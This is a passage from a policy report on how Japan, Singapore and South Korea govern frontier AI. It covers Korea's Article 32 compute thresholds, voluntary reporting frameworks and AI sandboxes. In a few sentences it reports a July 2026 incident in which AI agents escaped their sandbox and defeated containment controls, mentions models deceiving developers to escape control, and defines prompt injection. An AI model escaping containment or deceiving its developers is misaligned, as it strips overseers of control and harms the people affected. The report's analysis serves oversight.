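The remaining argument is that frontier duties belong first to the states where developers are based. This division of labour makes sense because those states can inspect laboratories, question employees and punish companies, but it protects other countries only if the home states use these powers. President Trump has dismissed renewed concerns about advanced AI as a "hoax", although he also oversaw a voluntary safety pact among technology executives. California has binding rules that mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that they leave the key term "extensively" undefined and provide no independent way to verify what companies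 report.

American and European regulators may have more power to act than these gaps suggest. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and concluded that "deploy" in most of them could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. If regulators or courts adopted that reading, some existing duties would apply to models still inside the companies that built them. Japan, Singapore and South Korea would benefit without changing their own laws, but they have little influence over that decision.

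## Whether South Korea's frontier safety duty covers any model

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act is the clearest binding duty on frontier models in the three countries, but officials said in January 2026 that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met its criteria. At the same briefing, The Korea Herald reported, they presented it as the world's first legal safety duty for frontier AI, although the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

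### What a developer would have to do

A company covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. According to 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, the duty is meant to prevent serious harm to society and reflects a concern that highly advanced AI could get out of control.

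The Act leaves the practical details to a notice from the science ministry, MSIT. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the first draft, from September 2025. A company would file its results three months after confirmation that the rules covered it, one month after any major change or new risk, and then every year.

MSIT published another draft in July 2026 that would require a company to report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it. The company would then have seven days from that report to describe its emergency measures, and fifteen days to explain the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat.

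BSA (2026), a software lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told MSIT that these deadlines were too short. It pointed out that the EU's AI Act generally allows 15 days for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. California also allows 15 days, unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. BSA also objected to the draft counting any actual violation of basic rights as an incident, since South Korea's constitution protects many rights, including privacy and property. It wanted companies to report only concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage.

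BSA reasonably argues that companies should not have to report every chatbot error to the minister. But its definition would probably leave out an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody died and the agents obtained limited private data. It is also narrower than the Californian law that BSA cites in support, which counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, even if nobody gets hurt. Officials could learn a lot from such near misses.

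### Three conditions, all of them required

The Act itself applies Article 32 to AI above a compute threshold and leaves the figure to a presidential decree, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. MSIT wrote the decree, which sets the figure and adds two more conditions. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) lists all three:

- **Compute:** the developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total to train the system.
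- **Technology:** the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- **Risk:** the system could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

A system that meets only two of these criteria is exempt. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the ministry chose the 10²⁶ threshold in light of advances in technology and foreign rules such as California's.

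MSIT has a lot of say over the other two conditions. Under the draft decree, the minister would publish criteria reflecting the state of AI technology and the degree of risk, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. MSIT then said it would finalise the decree without major changes, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. So even if a model passes the compute threshold, the duty doesn't apply until someone judges the model to be advanced and dangerous enough.

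The risk condition is also partly circular. Article 32 requires companies to look for serious risks, but it applies only to AI that already appears to pose them. A developer that has never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon can say it has no reason to think the model meets the condition. The EU largely avoids this problem by presuming systemic risk above its compute threshold, so a provider that disagrees has to argue its case.

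### How to count the compute

MSIT's draft guidelines allow three ways of measuring training compute: theoretical estimates, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs. A common theoretical estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives

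6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is just over the threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from hardware logs. Suppose it runs 100,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and average use is 40% of that capacity. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Under the 2026 draft, the compute total includes all computation related to training, such as preparing the data and fine-tuning. A company can leave out computation that did not contribute materially to the AI's performance, though BSA complains that MSIT has not defined a material contribution. The draft applies to the original developer and to any company whose "substantial modification" makes an AI system meet the three conditions.

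For example, a company might take an open model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and train it further with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which passes the threshold. If the modified model also met the other two conditions, the company would have to comply with all of Article 32, even though it supplied about 5% of the compute. The original developer, which supplied the rest, would have no obligations under the article.

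BSA objects that a company that modifies a model may know nothing about the original training data or test results, and asks MSIT to limit that company's duties to the risks it creates. This is reasonable for a small firm adapting a model to Korean legal documents, but it would mean that nobody has to assess the risks from the original training.

BSA also wants MSIT to state that Article 32 applies to AI models and not to the systems that companies build from them. In CSET's translation, the Act defines an "AI system" by the results it infers, such as predictions and decisions, which doesn't settle whether the article is limited to models. BSA largely agrees here with sceptics of deployment rules, who also want the focus to be on the model rather than on each product.

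### Which condition do the Grok models fail?

Published estimates put the training compute of two xAI models released in 2025 at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. If these estimates are right, both models exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Kim Kyeong-man, the MSIT deputy minister, said in January 2026 that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria for the frontier safety duty. ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026) reports that he described the duty as a precaution for future, very high-performance AI. He did not say which condition current models fail to meet.

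| Condition | Grok 4 in January 2026 | Could it explain MSIT's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by outside estimate | Only if the estimate is at least five times too high, or MSIT leaves out most of the training |
| Technology | Among the leading models at its release in mid-2025 | Perhaps, if newer models had overtaken it |
| Risk | Depends on how MSIT reads "broad and serious effects" | Yes, if MSIT thinks that no current model is dangerous enough |

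Outside estimates of compute can be far off because they rest on incomplete information about chips and training time. But even if the true figures were a quarter of the estimates, Grok 3 would be at 1.15 × 10²⁶ and Grok 4 at 1.25 × 10²⁶, both above the 10²⁶ threshold. The exclusion in the 2026 draft would not easily exempt Grok 3 either, since xAI would have to show that over 78% of the model's training compute contributed little to its performance.

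The technology condition could exclude Grok 4 because other developers had since released better models. But some model is always the most advanced, so this condition alone cannot exclude every model in the world unless MSIT has an absolute standard in mind. The technology and compute conditions together could exclude every model if those with the most training compute were out of date and the most advanced ones had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that would be quite a coincidence.

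The most likely explanation is the risk condition. The broadcaster SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* (2026) reports that MSIT considers an AI's design goals and how dangerous it is, along with its compute. If MSIT is thinking of loss of control or mass casualties, it may have concluded that no model available in January 2026 was dangerous enough to meet the condition.

That conclusion was debatable even then, because several developers had been unable to rule out a biological weapons risk from their own models in 2025. The decree requires only a risk of broad and serious effects, and a danger that the developer itself cannot rule out seems to qualify. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents defeated the controls meant to contain them, makes MSIT's position harder to defend.

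There is no public sign that MSIT has changed its position. In September its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called for responsible development rather than a slowdown, and the guideline revision that the Seoul Shinmun described concerned high-impact AI. ZDNet Korea went through the three conditions again in November and named no model that met them. Outsiders also have less information than they had about Grok, because there are no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026.

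### What the threshold misses

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed halved every year, an ability that took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years later, half the Korean threshold. The later model would be just as dangerous but exempt from Article 32, regardless of how its risks were assessed.

Reasoning at run time causes a similar problem, because the computing power a model uses to work out an answer does not count as training. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, let it reason for hours about how to break into a network, and stay below the threshold.

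MSIT also has to find out how much compute a developer used, but the developer holds the hardware logs and often does not publish the total. MSIT will investigate very little during the grace period, so a company that does not disclose a large training run takes little risk.

The law could make up for some of these weaknesses by covering any model that has either used a lot of compute or shown dangerous abilities in tests. South Korea's decree uses evidence about a model's abilities only to exempt models that have already passed the compute threshold. A model below the threshold therefore stays outside Article 32 even if its test results are alarming, and a model above it is also outside if MSIT does not consider it dangerous. 안 reports that a bill from August 2026 would let the state designate high-risk models directly.

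The threshold may change. MSIT set up a study group in March 2026 to improve the Act. BSA, which takes part in the group, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right measure, and has asked MSIT not to finalise the notice until the group has finished. Waiting would keep companies from preparing for rules that might soon change, but it would leave Article 32 without settled instructions for even longer.

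### The case for a narrow trigger

MSIT aimed to impose only the minimum necessary rules, and a high threshold keeps the burden off small firms because a start-up cannot run 100,000 advanced chips for a month. Even South Korea's larger AI companies have probably not reached the threshold, so the duty would fall on a few rich foreign developers that already employ safety teams.

This is a good argument for the compute condition. It is a much weaker argument for the technology and risk conditions, because a small firm that trains its own model from scratch is exempt even without them. They could protect a small firm that modifies a large model, but MSIT could do that more simply by defining a "substantial modification".

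Nobody can test ITIF's prediction that compute thresholds will mostly create paperwork while no company has to file anything.

Defenders can also say that the government can lower the threshold by decree, without going back to parliament, and that it can act fairly quickly. According to Shin & Kim, MSIT published a draft amendment to the decree, mostly about promoting the industry, on 21 May 2026 and planned for it to take effect on 21 July.

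But a lower threshold would not bring Grok 4 under the duty, since its training compute is apparently already five times the present one. If the risk condition exempts it, MSIT would have to change or reinterpret that condition. For example, it could presume that any model above 10²⁶ FLOP poses a serious risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The Act's text, as Chambers summarises it, would allow this, since the additional conditions come from the decree.

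### What a breach would cost

A company probably cannot be fined simply for breaching Article 32. 경향신문 reports in general terms that breaching the Act's duties can lead to the maximum fine of 30 million won (about US$20,000), but Cooley's more specific list of breaches that can lead to fines does not include a missing risk assessment. MSIT would first have to order the developer to produce the assessment, and could then fine the developer if it refused.

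The fine is tiny for a frontier developer. Foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if, among other criteria, their revenue exceeded one trillion won in the previous year. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of US$20 billion a year takes in the amount of the maximum fine in about half a minute. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be US$600 million for the same developer, 30,000 times as much.

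An order to suspend a service would cost the developer more. If the developer in this example earned 2% of its revenue in South Korea, it would lose about US$33 million from a month's suspension. However, Cooley says this power is for services that threaten safety, so MSIT might struggle to justify using it against a company that had only failed to submit its results.

Companies still cannot lawfully ignore Article 32. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column published by 정 (2026), the lawyer Lee Keun-woo notes that the grace period postpones the sanctions but not the duties. A developer whose model met all three conditions would already have to comply, even though it would have trouble knowing that the model met them.

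### What would count as evidence that it works

The easiest step for MSIT would be to publish a decision on one named model. Even a decision that Grok 4 is exempt would help if it included the compute figure MSIT accepted and the condition the model did not meet, because other developers could then judge whether the duty covers their own models.

A first submission would be stronger evidence, depending on its contents. A developer could send MSIT a copy of the safety policy on its website and change nothing. A useful submission would state the training compute, describe the tests for dangerous abilities and their results, and identify a risk the developer had reduced in response. MSIT would also need people able to judge the quality of the tests.

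The most convincing evidence would be an order that led a developer to change a model. For instance, MSIT might find that a developer had tested only the version of a model meant for the public, which refuses dangerous requests, and order the developer to test the version without those refusals. If the developer then found a problem and fixed it before release, Article 32 would have reduced a catastrophic risk that South Korea's rules for loan software and chatbots do not address.

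## How many firms follow the voluntary frameworks

South Korea's science ministry, MSIT, has yet to name a model that its frontier safety duty covers. For now, frontier developers in all three countries largely decide for themselves how much official advice to follow, and so do most firms that use AI. Counting the firms that follow it is difficult, because people use four different measures as if they were the same. Take the imaginary Singaporean bank whose chatbot leaked customers' details. It could count as a follower in any of these ways:

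- Membership: the bank joins a body such as the AI Verify Foundation, or signs a pledge.
- Self-declared adoption: someone at the bank tells a survey that it uses the official guidelines.
- Published reports: the bank describes its practices in a public document.
- Verified behaviour: an outsider checks what the bank does, for instance by testing the chatbot.

Many companies have joined or signed something. Fewer have published a detailed account of their practices, and outside checks on conduct are rare.

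### Members and signatories

The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains Singapore's testing toolkit, publishes its members' reasons for joining in *What our general members say*. A Philippine industry association describes its commitment to trustworthy AI, and a company called ABV says joining reinforces its role as a "safety layer for AI". These statements show what members want to be associated with, but not whether they have tested anything, and there appears to be no public count of completed AI Verify tests.

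Singapore also collects case studies. When Singapore launched its framework for AI agents, MDDI invited companies to submit examples of responsible deployment. A company whose agent had made a serious mistake, such as deleting the wrong database, would be unlikely to submit its case.

There is even less evidence for the rest of Southeast Asia. ASEAN, the regional association of states, published a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in 2025. Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance, and the Guide closely resembles Singapore's model framework. The region's ministers endorsed the Guide, but there seems to be no public survey of how many firms or ministries apply it, so any claim that it has changed corporate conduct is a guess.

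The best-known pledge by frontier developers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, including Samsung Electronics and Naver. Four more companies joined later, and none of the twenty is Japanese or Singaporean.

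According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this, which outsiders can check.

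### What firms say about themselves

The best figures on self-declared adoption come from Japan. MIC and METI report an online survey, held from 15 October to 7 November 2025, that drew 120 replies from 112 member firms of five industry associations. Of the respondents, 81% said their department knew about the AI Guidelines for Business, 35% said the whole company shared or used them, and 46% said their department had used the guidelines "and the like" in its work on AI governance.

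These figures probably overstate adoption across Japan. The associations mostly represent technology companies, and firms that care about AI governance were more likely to answer. The share that had used the guidelines rose from the previous year, but the sample also changed. The 2024 survey had 80 replies from members of three associations. The 2025 survey added two associations, including one devoted to AI governance, whose members alone could have raised the figure.

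The published results do not separate large firms from small ones. This is a serious omission, because the ministries' advisers had warned that small firms were only starting to use the guidelines.

Some of the firms' examples are more persuasive than the percentages because they describe changes in procedure. One firm added the guidelines to its information security risk assessment. Another has its staff read them together at the start of each development project. A third revises its internal checklist whenever the ministries update the guidelines. Nobody checked these accounts, but the firms could easily prove them.

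The ministries also asked which aspects of governance mattered most, allowing up to five choices. Security against attacks received 67 votes, false information 59 and privacy 48. Bias in the AI itself, the imaginary retailer's problem, received 11. None of the 18 named options specifically mentioned weapons or loss of control, so even a firm that followed the guidelines diligently might give little thought to catastrophic risk.

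In a separate business survey by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 68.9% of respondents said that their firm had a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, up from 49.7% a year earlier. This higher figure measures willingness to use AI, not compliance with the guidelines, because a firm could have such a policy without having read them.

By contrast, the most-quoted South Korean figure is that 98% of 101 AI start-ups had no system in place to comply with the AI Basic Act. It comes from a Startup Alliance survey, reported by Mok, in which nearly half also said they were unfamiliar with the Act's details. Unlike the Japanese guidelines, the Act is binding.

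Mok reported the survey less than two weeks after the Act took effect, so it measures readiness at the start, not how many start-ups comply now. The Startup Alliance had also complained that the law was vague, which gave its respondents some reason to stress how unprepared they were. But if the figure is even roughly right, only about two of the 101 firms were ready.

Enquiries to MSIT's support desk offer another clue. Yoo (2026) reported the desk's creation on the eve of the Act, in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. The desk received fewer than 60 online enquiries a month up to late September. A company that enquires has at least heard of the law, but it may enquire several times or do nothing after getting an answer, so the number of enquiries is not a count of compliant firms.

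### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

Japan started the Hiroshima Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. That December the group's digital ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly and making AI-generated content identifiable. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code.

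*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the original form as 39 questions in seven sections. A company explained how it identified risks and protected its systems, what it told users about a model's limits, and who was responsible when something went wrong. It also described how it labelled AI content, what safety research it supported, and how it tried to benefit society.

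The questions were open-ended, and Bogen and colleagues found that the first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. A reader would have struggled to tell whether OpenAI tested its models more thoroughly than Fujitsu.

The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the Hiroshima AI reporting framework in May 2026. It is simpler for small firms, covers AI agents, and asks different questions of model developers, application developers and deployers. Completing the form takes about three to four hours, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. That is little work for a company with a compliance department, though gathering the information may take longer.

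By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both years.

| Country | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Singapore | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Elsewhere | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The Japanese organizations that have reported include large companies such as Hitachi, NTT and Rakuten. South Korea's three reports came from a preparatory school, which reported twice, and a firm called By My Side Labs. Neither Samsung nor Naver has reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both years.

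At the May launch, the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to complete the new form, but by the end of November only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the public list. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those without one. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the rest may just be late.

The OECD does not review or verify the reports that companies submit, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. A company could therefore describe a testing programme it had never run and still be listed as a participant.

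Even so, reporting companies disclose more than most. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 32 of the top 100 did not acknowledge any AI risk. It estimates that the share is 62% among the largest 1,000. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. These figures suggest that companies are much more willing to discuss deployment risk than catastrophic risk. However, the sample leaves out unlisted developers, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it publicly.

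### The Seoul safety frameworks

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories, including Naver, had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices, and that IBM had summarised its existing practices. The remaining six, including Mistral AI and three Chinese developers, had published none.

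Samsung promised a framework for severe risks, but its document is about AI on phones, which seems poorly suited to that promise. The gap may matter little if Samsung trains no frontier models.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, Naver scored 10% and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its competitors would have scored 54%.

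These percentages look worse than they are, because the researchers borrowed their standard from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop it, and describe it as aspirational. The ranking also depends on their choices. Meta finished just above Google DeepMind here, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, put DeepMind well ahead. The researchers disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third, but this is still a reason to want a second opinion.

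Naver's low score seems to reflect real omissions. METR found that Naver's framework considers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons, and gives conditions for halting a deployment. But METR did not find capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger precautions. Without them, outsiders will have trouble telling when Naver should stop. The Seoul commitments had asked for thresholds.

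### Checks on what companies do

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promise, and companies may do more or less than that. As an example of a company doing less, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits) even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also included specific thresholds, which the company removed from the final version. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

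OpenAI is a more awkward case for defenders of voluntary frameworks, because its framework had the second-highest score, 33%, and the company had reported under the Hiroshima Process in April 2025. Neither prevented the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI might have had more incidents without them.

Broader attempts to score conduct are hard to interpret because careful companies volunteer first. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government from July 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored at least 66%, and companies that had signed earlier generally did better. The study suggests that the earliest signatories' business practices fitted the promises better. If so, a high score may reflect which companies chose to sign more than any effect of signing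 on their conduct.

The governments of Japan, Singapore and South Korea have published little evidence of their own on how many firms follow their voluntary frameworks. Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, probably knows the most about what firms actually do, because it inspects banks. But nobody can measure compliance with its new guidelines until they start to take effect in October 2027.

### Why companies take part

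A firm may follow voluntary advice because a customer demands it, because a regulator is watching or because it wants a good reputation. There is little evidence that customers demand it. Some firms in the Japanese survey consulted the guidelines when reviewing contracts or agreeing on data quality with clients, which could spread good practice along a supply chain. The ministries published no figure for how often using the guidelines decided a sale. Business customers could in principle use Hiroshima reports to compare suppliers, but the reports are hard to compare.

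Reputation explains the Hiroshima reports better, and a company's reputation with its own government seems to matter a lot. Japan launched the process, and Japanese organisations published more of the 2025 reports than those of any other country. French organisations published none that year. In 2026 France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of a new, simpler form, and ten French reports followed. South Korea and Singapore do not belong to the G7, and few of their companies have published reports. The simpler form may explain some of the French increase, but it was equally available to firms in Singapore.

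Binding law is a strong competing explanation for why frontier developers publish frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Stelling and colleagues note that California can now fine a large developer up to US$1 million for violating its own framework. Concern for reputation led most of the Seoul signatories to publish something before those laws applied, but eight signatories still lacked a proper framework.

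The law may also have encouraged companies to promise less, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has an obvious reason to write one that is easy to comply with. The index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Competition is at least as likely a cause.

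The best-documented cases suggest that companies publish at all because of their reputation, and publish more because of supervision. This is awkward for Japan, Singapore and South Korea, because the supervision that frontier developers seem to have responded to came from the EU and California.

### What data would settle it

To find out whether voluntary adoption changes conduct, researchers need to observe the same firms before and after adopting a framework, and compare them with firms that did not adopt it. For example, researchers could test the chatbots of 50 banks that adopt a guideline and 50 that do not, both before and after the adoption, and record how often each group's chatbots leak customer data.

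| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that adopt the guideline | 3% | 2% | −1 point |
| Banks that do not | 6% | 5% | −1 point |

The estimated effect of the guideline is (2 − 3) − (5 − 6) = 0. Adopters leaked three points less than non-adopters in both years, and both groups improved by one point, perhaps because they bought better models. Someone who saw only the second year might wrongly credit the guideline for the gap. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same pace without the guideline. Choosing at random which banks receive help with the guideline would remove most of the doubt about that assumption.

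Saeri and colleagues cite research that makes a similar comparison for climate reporting. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. Because that disclosure was mandatory, the result supports a reporting law more than a voluntary form.

Researchers could soon run a comparable test in South Korea, where fines and routine investigations could begin after 22 January 2027. Those who tested AI services before that date could repeat the tests afterwards. If firms improved only once MSIT could fine them, the guidance period would have achieved little by itself. Researchers could run a similar test in Singapore if they collect the first results before the MAS guidelines take effect.

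Too few companies develop frontier models for statistics of this kind. An outside auditor would instead need dated internal records of what a company's tests found, what its framework required and what its managers then did. If a model crossed a threshold and the company still released it on the original date with no new safeguards, the framework made no difference on that occasion.

The Japanese ministries could improve their evidence at almost no cost by recording each firm's size in the next survey and asking those that claim to use the guidelines to name one internal rule they changed as a result.

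## What regulatory and assurance sandboxes test

The term "sandbox" covers two kinds of programme. In a regulatory sandbox, officials temporarily relax a rule for a firm, or tell the firm how the rule applies, so that it can run a supervised trial. An assurance sandbox pairs firms that deploy AI with specialist testers and relaxes no rules. Japan and South Korea rely on regulatory sandboxes. Singapore has those too, including one for financial technology that its financial regulator, MAS, opened in 2016, but its main sandbox for AI is an assurance sandbox.

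Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment, like the one OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. The government programmes are not sandboxes in that sense, although a programme for frontier models would have to include one.

### Japan: trials that mostly fit the existing law

Japan created its regulatory sandbox in 2018 because officials were reluctant to change rules without data, and companies could not collect that data while the rules prevented trials (Yamamoto and Kusu, *Regulatory Sandbox*, 2025). The scheme became permanent in 2021.

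Luup, a company that wanted to rent out electric scooters, went through the whole sandbox process. A firm can start by consulting a team in the Cabinet Secretariat, which helps it design the trial and approaches the ministries. The firm then applies to the authorities responsible for the relevant rules, and an expert committee reviews the ministers' opinion of the plan. Luup applied on 2 October 2019 and had approval by 17 October. It then lent scooters free of charge to adult students and staff on a university campus and collected data on safety and demand.

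In the last step, the ministries consider whether to change the rules. Yamamoto and Kusu credit the trial with an amendment to the Road Traffic Act in April 2022, which took effect in July 2023. Riders aged 16 or over no longer need a licence and may choose whether to wear a helmet. The reform also tightened one rule, lowering the maximum speed for these scooters from 30 to 20 km/h.

Luup could use unlicensed riders because a campus does not legally count as a public road. *The Regulatory Sandbox*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, encourages firms to design trials that need no special exemption, as exemptions take longer to prepare. The Secretariat lists 33 plans that ministers had approved by March 2025 and marks only one, a peer-to-peer insurance scheme, as having received special measures, so most trials in Japan's regulatory sandbox seem to have suspended no rule.

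The 33 plans involved 152 organisations, but 113 of those were property firms in a single trial of electronic documents. Seven plans tested ways of recording transactions on a blockchain. None of the plans' titles mentions AI. The closest is a 2021 trial of an unmanned café with robots, which may not have used AI.

Recent use of Japan's regulatory sandbox has been low. METI's *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果（令和8年1月～3月）* (2026) records no sandbox approvals under METI in the year to March 2026, and 21 since the scheme began. Under a related scheme, ministries tell a firm whether a rule applies to its planned business. METI counted 125 preliminary consultations for that scheme from June 2024 to March 2025, of which only 21 led to a formal enquiry.

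Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledged in a reform plan, which the Cabinet adopted in July 2026, that many ministries made little use of such schemes, that procedures were long and the forms burdensome, and that few consultations ended in approval. The Cabinet told officials to study faster approval for the sandbox, with AI among the first fields, and to open a single desk for AI firms that don't know which ministry to ask.

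In February, one member of Japan's regulatory reform council proposed a permanent, faster system of trials led by companies, and another wanted firms to start under provisional rules, with audits as a safeguard, according to a Cabinet Office briefing from June 2026. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in March that she would encourage greater use of the sandbox.

### South Korea: exemptions for AI training data

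South Korea approves far more projects. MSIT's ICT sandbox began in 2019 and is one of several. The others cover industry, finance, small businesses and transport. By November 2020 the sandboxes had approved 364 projects, according to Asia Economy's *364 Cases Approved Including Mobile Electronic Notices and Shared Beauty Salons*, and the government had helped pay for many of the trials.

The ICT sandbox has two main instruments. A trial exemption lets a firm test a product that an existing rule blocks, usually within a limited area and period. A temporary permit lets a firm sell a product that appears safe while the government writes the missing rules. In a December 2020 round, MSIT granted five temporary permits and one trial exemption, as Koo reported in *Mobile Driver's License and IoT Circuit Breaker to Launch*. Earlier that year, the government had planned to let a successful trial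 lead to a temporary permit, so that a firm with a safe product would not have to stop when its exemption ran out.

The best-documented AI cases concern video. Self-driving vehicles and delivery robots learn to recognise pedestrians from street footage, but privacy law required firms to blur what their moving cameras recorded. In 2024, after consulting the privacy regulator, MSIT let Kakao Mobility, 42dot, the food delivery company Woowa Brothers and the robot maker Neubility use the original footage, The Asia Business Daily reported. In May 2026, the ICT sandbox committee approved another Neubility project to improve its delivery robots, according to Asia Economy's *Delivery Robots to Train With Unaltered Footage, Boosting Autonomous Driving Safety*.

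Trials like these can show whether a robot recognises people more reliably after training on unblurred video. The government claims an improvement of up to 25%. The trials also create a privacy risk for passers-by, who, unlike Luup's riders, did not agree to take part.

Other AI projects relax different protections. MLex's *South Korea designates two AI projects for regulatory sandbox program* (2025) describes one that would let AI programs on financial firms' internal networks use services available only outside those networks. South Korea has long kept these networks separate from the internet for security. The trial could teach regulators something about frontier risk if they check whether the connection gives attackers a way in, as well as whether bank staff find the AI useful.

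### Singapore: specialists test working products

Singapore's assurance work began with the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox in October 2023. IMDA used it to bring together model developers, testers and companies that deploy AI to work with a draft catalogue of tests for language models. The results were meant to show which tests were missing, especially for particular industries and cultures.

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to test working products. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore. According to TechNode Global, the pilot covered ten industries, including finance, health care and human resources. The products included an airport assistant, a health adviser and a tool for investigating money laundering.

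AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that almost all the products tested were already in use, mostly with a person checking the output. This gave testers realistic material, but customers or staff had been relying on most of the products before they were tested.

The pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox on 7 July 2025. *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (Siew, 2025) reported that IMDA was expanding it to cover AI agents, data leakage and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI will read, such as an email, and the AI follows them as if they came from its user.

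In the new sandbox, the testing company Dynamo AI checked a customer service chatbot from Fourtitude for the four risks in the early version of IMDA's Starter Kit, and for how it handled religion, race, politics and royalty. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections* describes their main lesson as being that a company cannot simply copy guardrails from one product to another. The same filter would be either too loose for a country where a joke about a king may be a crime or too strict for one where it is harmless.

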